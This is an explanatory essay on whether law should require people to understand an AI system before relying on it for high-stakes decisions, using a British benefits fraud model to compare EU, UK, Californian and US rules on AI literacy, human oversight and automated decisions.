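# Should the law require people to understand an AI system before relying on it for high-stakes decisions?

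## What it means to understand an AI system before relying on it

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a job interview, a loan or a course of treatment. In many of these settings, a caseworker, recruiter or doctor still reads the system's output and acts on it. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, carry out a task or supply a recommendation that a person then relies on. A decision is high-stakes when it can seriously affect someone's health, safety, liberty, livelihood or legal rights. Lawmakers disagree about what people should know before they delegate such decisions. One option is a minimum-understanding rule, a law that forbids or penalises high-stakes delegation unless the person using the system meets a set level of understanding. Others would rather place duties on organisations, or regulate results without regulating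 what users know. All of these positions assume some idea of what there is to understand about an AI system, and a British benefits case shows how many different things that could be.

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. The National Audit Office reports in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to flag requests that may be fraudulent. According to the DWP's public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model estimates the probability of fraud. If it rates a request as high risk, an employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the payment. The DWP told MPs that employees rejected about 7,000 flagged requests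 over three years.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 supplies two useful terms, though it does not govern a British ministry. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service, and the deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it under its own authority. The DWP built this model without outside help and runs it, so it is both. The employee is the operator, which here means the individual who uses or supervises the system. The AI Act uses that word more broadly, including for providers, deployers and distributors. The claimant, who may need the money for this week's bills, is the decision subject.

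The DWP designed this process so that the employee knows nothing about the model. She receives no risk rating. To limit bias in her judgement, the department mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones and does not tell her that a model made the referral. The record lists "N/A" under "required training".

Suppose instead that the officer sees a fraud score of 82 out of 100 beside the claimant's name and must decide whether to withhold the money. Such an officer is hypothetical for the advances model, but the DWP does score claimants. It also generates a risk score for every housing benefit recipient, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. What would the officer need to know to use the score well?

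### Four things the officer might understand

She might understand how AI works in general, including that a model of this kind learns patterns from past cases and that its output is an estimate, not a finding of fact. Introductory courses teach this, and it is part of what the AI Act calls AI literacy, the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way. The *AI literacy* guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends training in stages, starting with terms, history and an overview of technologies, and later covering the technical aspects and specific risks of the AI actually in use. An officer could pass the introductory stage without knowing how often this model is wrong.

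Understanding an AI system means knowing that particular system's capacities, error rates and limits. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment (2025) found the model around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random sample. The department also estimated fraud and error at between £0 and £60 million out of £0.8 billion in advances, or 7.5% at most. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, a model three times better than random selection would be right in about 22 or 23 of every hundred flags, and the rest would fall on honest people. (This is a rough calculation because it treats a share of money as a share of requests.) A general course may have warned the officer about rare events and false alarms, but it cannot supply these figures.

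The model's errors were also uneven across age groups. It referred some older groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, although its referrals of older people were less often correct. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The DWP judged concerns about discrimination to be minimal and undertook to retrain the model. The IMA, a citizens' rights watchdog, said in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied with the safeguards. An officer looking at a score of 82 for a sixty-year-old would still want to know about the age disparity and whether it had persisted after the retraining. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, notes in its *Checklist on human intervention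 on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a change in a system's logic can make earlier staff training obsolete.

None of this explains why this claimant scored 82. The EDPS lists the reasons for a particular output as a separate item, and suggests plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision under review. If the screen shows that a newly opened bank account raised the score, the officer can ask the claimant about it. But without knowledge of the system, she cannot tell whether new accounts are a good sign of fraud or merely common among people who have recently moved to the country. An analyst at headquarters may know every error rate and still be unable to explain an individual claimant's score.

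The officer also needs to understand that she has the authority, and the duty, to disagree with the model. She may know its weaknesses and the reasons for the score, yet still decline the payment because she believes her manager expects her to. The EDPS therefore wants the task description to include the power to override the system's decisions and the power to halt the whole system without reprisal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, similarly holds that a person must be able to tell which decisions are hers, "however confidently the AI offers to make them".

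Knowing that one has authority is different from having it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: the person has an action available that would avert the risk, knows when and how to take it, controls her own conduct, and wants to avert the risk. Only one of the four is about knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines expertise and a correct grasp of the situation with permissions and willingness to act. An officer who understands the system well may still catch none of its errors if she has too many files to read.

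The DWP's real employee, by contrast, knows that the decision is hers but knows none of the rest. Whether she is a good safeguard depends on whether she can find out for herself if the request is genuine.

### Understanding a system and checking its output

In July 2026 a function found with an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in every dimension above two. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts that the function was short enough to fit into one social media post, which made it easy for other mathematicians to verify. They could do this without knowing anything about how the model had arrived at it. By contrast, the engineers who trained the fraud model may understand it as well as anyone can and still be unable to say whether a given claimant is lying.

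*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a theory on this difference. Fok and Weld argue that an AI system's explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. In their example, an AI says there is a way through a maze. A person given only that answer must trust it blindly or solve the maze herself. If the AI also highlights a path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A bad path does not prove that no good one exists, so even this check works better for some answers than for others. Most explanations instead show which features weighed most in the model's calculation, as the note about the new bank account does. Fok and Weld find that such explanations do not let people verify the result in tasks such as fraud detection. An officer may find the note reassuring but still be no closer to knowing whether the request is honest.

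*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing AI takes little competence where an easy check exists and full competence in the subject where none does. It adds that the tasks for which AI is most useful typically have no such check. The benefits case falls somewhere between. The officer can ask for documents and compare them with the claim, which takes skill in benefits work but very little knowledge of AI. It also takes time, and the DWP adopted its targeted approach in place of a rule that every claimant attend an appointment to verify their circumstances.

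A legal requirement to understand an AI system would do the least good where the operator can check the output directly, and more where she cannot. For example, an official who reads a score predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend cannot check it against an event that has not yet happened. She has little basis for judging the score except what she knows of the system's record.

### Acting in every decision, or supervising

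What an operator needs to know also depends on her role in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles by how they causally affect the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process runs by default without her but she can step in to prevent, change or override the result. The two can look almost alike. Software that acts once a human approves has her in the loop, while software that gives her a short time to object and then goes ahead has her on it.

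The DWP's employee is in the loop for every request that reaches her, but other requests can go through automatically. A colleague who studies the referral figures and orders the model's retraining is on the loop, and acts after the decisions have been made. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous supervision, as opposed to real-time supervision. They add a third mode, in which a person sets the limits of permissible behaviour in advance and revises them based on experience. Of the three, only real-time supervision can help the claimant whose case is being decided now.

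The colleague with the figures needs to understand the system, especially its error rates, but not the reasons for any single score, while the officer at the gate needs to know the facts in the file. Supervision is not the easier job, because it requires steady vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part.

The EDPS (2025) defines human oversight as requiring a person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Requiring a person's approval is not enough to meet this definition. An officer who must click "approve" before any payment stops, but who clicks without real review, is rubber-stamping decisions rather than overseeing the system. One person can both help to run a process and oversee it, and often nobody else is available, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps to run a process may lose the critical distance needed to oversee it.

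### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

People also defer to machines without meaning to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms. The officer may refuse an honest claimant because the score is high, even though the payslips on her desk are in order. Or she may accept a forged document because the system did not flag it.

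General suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because an officer who ignored every score would never be misled by one but would also lose whatever the model gets right. Researchers therefore use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires both the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and the readiness to act accordingly. Accepting bad advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is called under-reliance.

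To measure any of this, experimenters need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. Suppose the officer reads the file, forms a view and only then sees the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies what she does next. If she was right and the score is wrong, keeping her view is correct self-reliance and giving it up is over-reliance. If she was wrong and the score is right, changing her mind is correct AI reliance and keeping her view is incorrect self-reliance. A test that included only wrong scores would reward an officer who disagreed with everything, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls for measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

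Even a sensible officer will sometimes make mistakes by following a tool that is usually better than she is. Fok and Weld distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it, and by the second standard she may have done nothing wrong. A legal rule about what people must understand in advance should judge strategy. It can require her to have good reason to trust or distrust the score, but not to be right every time.

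### Three forms a rule can take

Legislators who want operators to understand AI can impose a duty of result, impose a duty of effort, or make understanding a condition for escaping other rules. Contract lawyers have long separated the first two. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, an international statement of contract law reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a party with a duty of result must achieve a specific result, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances.

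A minimum-understanding rule imposes a duty of result, so if the officer does not reach the required level, somebody has broken the law. Under a duty of effort, the department must take reasonable steps, such as providing a decent course, and it has complied even if she learns nothing from it. The EU moved towards a duty of effort in July 2026. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strict obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

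A condition, by contrast, lets an organisation use operators who don't understand the system, but attaches legal consequences to doing so. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making apply when a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the text quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The law firm Littler advises that if an employer meets this test, the regulations do not cover its hiring software at all.

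British data protection law has a similar structure. A significant decision counts as solely automated, and brings extra safeguards for the person it affects, if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. In its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, expects the human to have authority to alter the decision and enough training to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The officer who sees the score of 82 could meet that description with some training. The DWP's actual employee has full authority over the payment and reviews the evidence for herself, but she cannot understand the limitations of a system when she does not know that it sent her the case.

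## What current laws require the person relying on AI to know

No general law in the European Union, Britain or the United States forbids people from relying on an AI system they do not understand. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because some of the duties it places on organisations that build and use AI systems concern what their staff know. Under data protection law in Europe and California, a reviewer's understanding of the output helps determine whether a decision counts as made by a person or a machine, and therefore which safeguards apply. American medical device law makes a similar distinction for software that advises doctors.

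### The AI literacy duty before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, has the widest reach of these rules. It binds the providers and deployers of every AI system, including systems that pose little risk, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no similar provision, and the European Parliament added it during the negotiations.

The first version of the Act required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems on their behalf. It did not define a sufficient level. Organisations had to consider what these people already knew, the setting in which the system would be used, and the people it would be used on. A benefits agency therefore had to consider its claimants when planning training for its caseworkers.

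In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty from organisations and having the Commission and the member states encourage AI literacy instead. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept a duty on organisations but made it less demanding. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

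Under the amended article, organisations need only support AI literacy among the same people, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions. They differ less than one might expect, because the old duty already ran only to an organisation's "best extent". A firm that trained its people conscientiously had probably complied even if one of them fell short. But a regulator could have asked what level the firm was aiming for and whether its training, such as a half-hour video, was likely to achieve it. It is much harder to ask that of a firm that need only support the development of literacy. Lewis Silkin advises organisations to document their training and awareness programmes, but says they need not certify anyone's competence.

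Recital 8 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives poor fit and the burden on smaller firms as the legislators' reasons. The legislators relied on stakeholder reports and on data, but the recital gives no figures. They added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for organisations whatever the law requires. They call literacy crucial for informed decisions about deploying AI, and they don't suggest that it fails to improve how staff use AI.

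The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states are represented, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The recital mentions the EU's digital competence framework for citizens and an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools as possible starting points. Such frameworks cover AI in general, not the particular system a caseworker uses.

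Article 4 also leaves some people out. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers "affected persons", such as benefit claimants and job applicants, but the article does not require anyone to teach them. Someone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer and has no deployer's duties. The Act therefore does not require a woman to know anything about AI before she asks a chatbot whether her chest pain can wait until Monday, even though her life may depend on the answer. A doctor in sole practice who uses AI at work is a deployer, but the duty concerns her staff and others who act on her behalf, so it is doubtful whether she must do anything about her own AI literacy.

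The EU AI Act sets no EU-wide fine for breaching Article 4, the AI literacy duty. Article 99 sets maximum fines only for breaches of certain other provisions. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the penalty for breaching Article 4 depends on national law.

### What providers of high-risk systems must make possible

The stricter duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. "High-risk" does not mean the same as "high-stakes", because it depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose for the system and much less on the consequences of a given answer. Annex III lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring creditworthiness, marking students' work and deciding on public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, including medical devices. A lawyer who relies on a general-purpose chatbot to tell a tenant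 that she has no defence against eviction makes a high-stakes decision, but probably not with a high-risk system.

Imagine that the officer with the fraud score of 82 worked for a benefits agency in an EU country. Systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits are on the Annex III list, so hers would probably be high-risk. Under Article 13, the provider would have to supply instructions for use that the agency could understand. They must include:

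- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy to expect, with the metrics used to test it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer to interpret the output

If this article had applied to the DWP's advances model, its weaker performance on some older claimants would have been an obvious thing to disclose. The article's qualifiers give the provider some discretion, but much of what the officer needs to know about the system should reach her agency in writing.

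Article 13 of the EU AI Act concerns information for deployers, so an agency could file the instructions with its procurement papers and never show them to the person using the system. Article 14, on human oversight, applies more directly to the individual. A provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are "enabled", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in a particular case, and halt the system.

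Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the officer is "enabled" to understand it, but it does not require the officer to understand it. A provider that builds a clear screen, explains the error rates and fits a stop button has complied even if the officer never reads the explanation.

The clause on automation bias has drawn particular criticism. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question whether legislators should have required only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the bias itself. For example, an officer who has four minutes for each file may know that she is deferring to the score but lack the time to check it. Her agency sets that limit, and the provider has little influence over it.

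### The competence a deployer must find

Deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This is the closest the Act comes to a general minimum-understanding rule. A deployer that assigns someone without the necessary competence breaks the law, regardless of how much training it paid for. The July 2026 disclaimer does not change this, because it limits the obligation in Article 4, not the one in Article 26. Lewis Silkin likewise advises that the more specific requirements on competence and training remain.

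The Act does not specify how much competence is necessary, or in what. One sensible reading draws on Article 14. If oversight means monitoring a system and knowing when to override it, then a person who does not understand the system's limitations lacks the necessary competence. But an agency could also argue that the competence required is long experience of benefits fraud, and that argument has some force when the officer can check payslips against a claim.

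The duty also covers only the people whom the deployer assigns to oversight, and a person can act on an AI system's output all day without having that role. An agency might appoint one well-trained supervisor to watch the referral figures and leave fifty caseworkers to act on scores with whatever literacy training they received under Article 4. Article 26 probably helps an agency that wants to work this way, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. The duty and the fine both fall on the deployer, so an employed overseer is not penalised under the Act for what she doesn't know.

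The Act does require competent people to check a system's output before anyone acts on it in one field, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera footage against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it, and the system's logs must record who they were. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are among the most likely users, but they are exempt from the two-person requirement where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The reviewers' task is also easier than most oversight, because they can compare two faces themselves. The Act is therefore strictest where a person can check the output without knowing much about the system.

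The rights of people subject to AI-assisted decisions indirectly affect what deployers need to know. Deployers must tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by such a decision may demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a claimant asks why the agency stopped her payment, the number 82 is not a sufficient answer, so someone at the agency has to know what the number meant and how the officer used it.

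A provider that breaches its duties in Articles 13 and 14, or a deployer that breaches its duties in Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities, such as a benefits agency, can be fined.

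### Postponed duties and unfinished guidance

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but a few days before that date the Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. The legislators explained in recital 2 that compliance had become more burdensome than they expected because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess compliance.

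A high-risk system already in use when the duties start falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The officer's agency could therefore have introduced its scoring system this year, left it unchanged, and had no legal duty to find a competent overseer until August 2030. A private employer with an unchanged recruitment tool has no deadline.

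Article 86, the right to an explanation, lies outside the postponed chapters, so going by the timetable, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. So in December 2026, the weakened Article 4 is the only provision of the Act about what AI users know that organisations clearly have to obey.

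Organisations that want to prepare for the rest have little guidance. The Act instructs the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on deployers' duties. On 19 May 2026 the Commission released a draft on which systems count as high-risk, after missing a February deadline, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only classification and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. No official EU text yet explains what competence an overseer needs.

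Technical standards are a little further along. Under the Act, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies have written at the Commission's request and the EU has cited in its Official Journal. The EU cited the first one under the Act, on quality management, on 14 October 2026. Others are still in development, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), and the standard on human oversight is one of these. In December 2025, when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, issued a non-binding guide to oversight as a stopgap, a single draft standard covered oversight, logging and transparency. Oversight now has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published in August 2026 and opened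 to public comment until 7 October.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists awareness of automation bias and testing for it separately, which suggests that the drafters may require providers to test whether people over-rely on a system as well as warn them about it. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, training material, and cases in which no human could intervene in real time. Only reviewers of biometric matches have their own clause on the competency they need.

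Even a finished standard would leave a gap, because harmonised standards of this kind spell out the requirements for high-risk systems, which bind providers, while the duty to assign competent people binds deployers. An agency could buy a system that fully complies with the oversight standard and still not know whom it may assign to oversee it. The drafting has also taken place largely out of public view. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

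### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, regulated automated decisions before the AI Act did. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also insist on human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

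Article 22 of the GDPR does not require anyone to understand an AI system, but understanding can matter in deciding whether the article applies. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a human being really takes the decision. The EU's data protection authorities explained what kind of human involvement is enough in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who cannot make sense of the system's output will struggle to show that she was competent to depart from it.

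Courts have enforced the distinction between meaningful and symbolic human review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud, finding that the company's human review was little more than a symbolic act. The requirement for meaningful review applies regardless of who made the software. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) points out that Uber owed meaningful human involvement even though it had built its own system, because Article 22 of the GDPR does not follow the AI Act's division between developers and deployers.

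In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a harder case, in which one company computed the score and another made the decision. A lender had rejected a woman's loan application after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

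The Court rejected that view, under which SCHUFA's scoring was only preparation and fell outside Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was poor. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated but claimed to decide nothing, while the lender made the decision but generally could not have explained the score. If Article 22 covered neither of them, the applicant would have had nobody to turn to for an explanation.

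Under the judgment, Article 22 applies to the company that computed the score if a bank's loan officer follows that score in practice, even if she has full authority to approve the application. The Court considered how heavily lenders relied on the score, but not what their staff understood. Understanding still affects reliance, because an officer who knows nothing about how a score was made or how often it is wrong has few grounds for departing from it.

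A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The Court held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. European law therefore specifies more clearly what the decision subject must be able to understand than what the loan officer must. Infringements of Article 22 can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

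### Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by automated means, provided that they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that rest on sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted.

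Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into legislation, whereas the EU's authorities had left it to guidelines. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. The statute does not say what the human must know. The expectation that reviewers understand the system comes from the Information Commissioner's draft guidance of March 2026, which does not bind courts. If a department's reviewers fall short, its decision is treated as solely automated. Such a decision is usually lawful as long as the department provides the required safeguards. If it does not, it faces a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover.

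California's regulations make understanding part of the definition of the technology they cover. They apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but a business is exempt if its reviewer passes the three-part test of knowledge, analysis and authority. The privacy agency's draft of November 2024 was broader. It also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, so an employer whose recruiter relied on a score in this way would have been covered however well she understood it. After objections from business and the governor, the agency narrowed the definition in 2025 to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the reviewer's knowledge began to count towards an exemption.

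The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then tell people about the technology before using it on them, explain its use on request, and in many cases let them opt out. A business can skip some opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Penalties are up to about $2,700 for each violation and about $8,000 for an intentional one, so the total can be large for an employer with thousands of applicants.

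California requires less knowledge than the British draft does. A recruiter who knows that a score of 82 is high and that she should weigh it against the candidate's references could plausibly claim to know how to interpret and use it, even if she doesn't know how often such scores are wrong. Under the British draft, she would have to know something about the system's limitations. In both places, the organisation has a reason to overstate its reviewers' involvement.

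### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software when she decides about an individual patient. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly cannot qualify.

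A program that suggests an antibiotic might meet the test by citing the treatment guideline it followed and listing the allergies and laboratory results it used, so that the doctor can go through the reasoning herself. She has to be able to understand the basis for the recommendation, not how the program works. A system that reported only which drug its model ranked highest would have trouble qualifying, however accurate it was.

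In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. It recommended that developers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also excluded software that produced one specific recommendation or supported urgent decisions. The agency was concerned about automation bias, since a doctor given only one option and no time to consider others is likely to take it.

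The FDA relaxed this guidance in January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This enforcement policy doesn't change the statute. Developers can now offer a doctor one answer where they previously had reason to add alternatives nobody would choose. Doctors may not check a single answer as carefully as they would have checked a list.

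The exemption puts no duty on doctors. It depends on what the developer enables them to review, and a doctor who accepts every suggestion without reviewing it does not violate device law. The law also allows software that doctors cannot review, but treats it as a medical device, and its developer may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. In effect, Congress has let a doctor's ability to check a recommendation substitute for FDA review of the software.

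### The rules compared

The table shows each rule as of December 2026. Fines for companies are maximums, and percentages are of worldwide annual turnover.

| Rule | Who must understand what | Form of rule | When it applies | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who use AI for the organisation: AI literacy, to no fixed level | Duty of effort on providers and deployers | Since February 2025; weaker version since 27 July 2026 | Depends on national law |
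| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14(4) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities, limits and output | Duty on providers to design and document the system accordingly | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people must verify each biometric match | Condition for acting on the match | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
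| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers: the "necessary" competence and training | Duty of result on deployers, at an undefined level | December 2027 or August 2028; by August 2030 for older public-authority systems | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reviewer: enough to be competent to change the decision | Condition for avoiding the limits on automated decisions | Since May 2018 | €20 million or 4% |
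| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Reviewer: logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to draft guidance | Condition for avoiding extra safeguards | Since February 2026 | £17.5 million or 4% |
| California privacy regulations | Reviewer: how to interpret and use the output | Condition for falling outside the rules | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
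| US Cures Act, clinical software | Health professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation | Condition for exempting the software from device regulation | Since December 2016; FDA guidance revised January 2026 | Software counts as a medical device; FDA can act against unauthorised sale |

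## The case for a legal minimum of understanding

A minimum-understanding rule would go further than any of these laws, and few of the people likely to support one have asked for it. Most of them want stronger duties on organisations or a ban on systems that people cannot understand, although their reasons often support a stricter rule than the one they propose.

### What the advocates ask for

In January 2026 EU legislators were considering the Commission's plan to relieve organisations of the AI literacy duty, which requires them to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) asked legislators to keep the duty, because merely encouraging organisations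 to train people would "ultimately undermine its very objective". It said the Commission and regulators could publish guidance if organisations found the duty hard to follow. It did not ask for a test, or for a level that every individual must reach.

Civil society groups made similar demands after the negotiators reached their deal in May. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital and human rights organisations, urged the European Parliament to reject the whole package. On literacy, the groups argued that nobody would accept safety-critical professionals operating complex systems without proper training, and that the same should hold where AI affects people's rights or access to services. ECNL, one of the nine, warned in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that operators may lack the skills or confidence to challenge AI in welfare allocation and predictive policing. The groups were defending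 the old Article 4, which never required individual licences, although their comparison with safety-critical professionals, taken literally, would lead to them, since most countries license pilots.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would change the systems instead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she considers a rule against using a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require a company introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules did about as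 well on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, so a judge could apply it by hand.

Rudin's proposals would bind the organisations that produce and sell models, so a judge could still use the simple model without understanding it. The proposals would also affect some kinds of AI much more than others. Rudin writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that simple models match complicated ones on most problems where the data fit in a table and the outcome is noisy, meaning that people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes. Noise leaves many models about equally accurate, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Complex neural networks dominate in computer vision and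 language. Her proposals would therefore probably cover the benefits officer's fraud score but hardly affect a language model that summarises the claimant's file.

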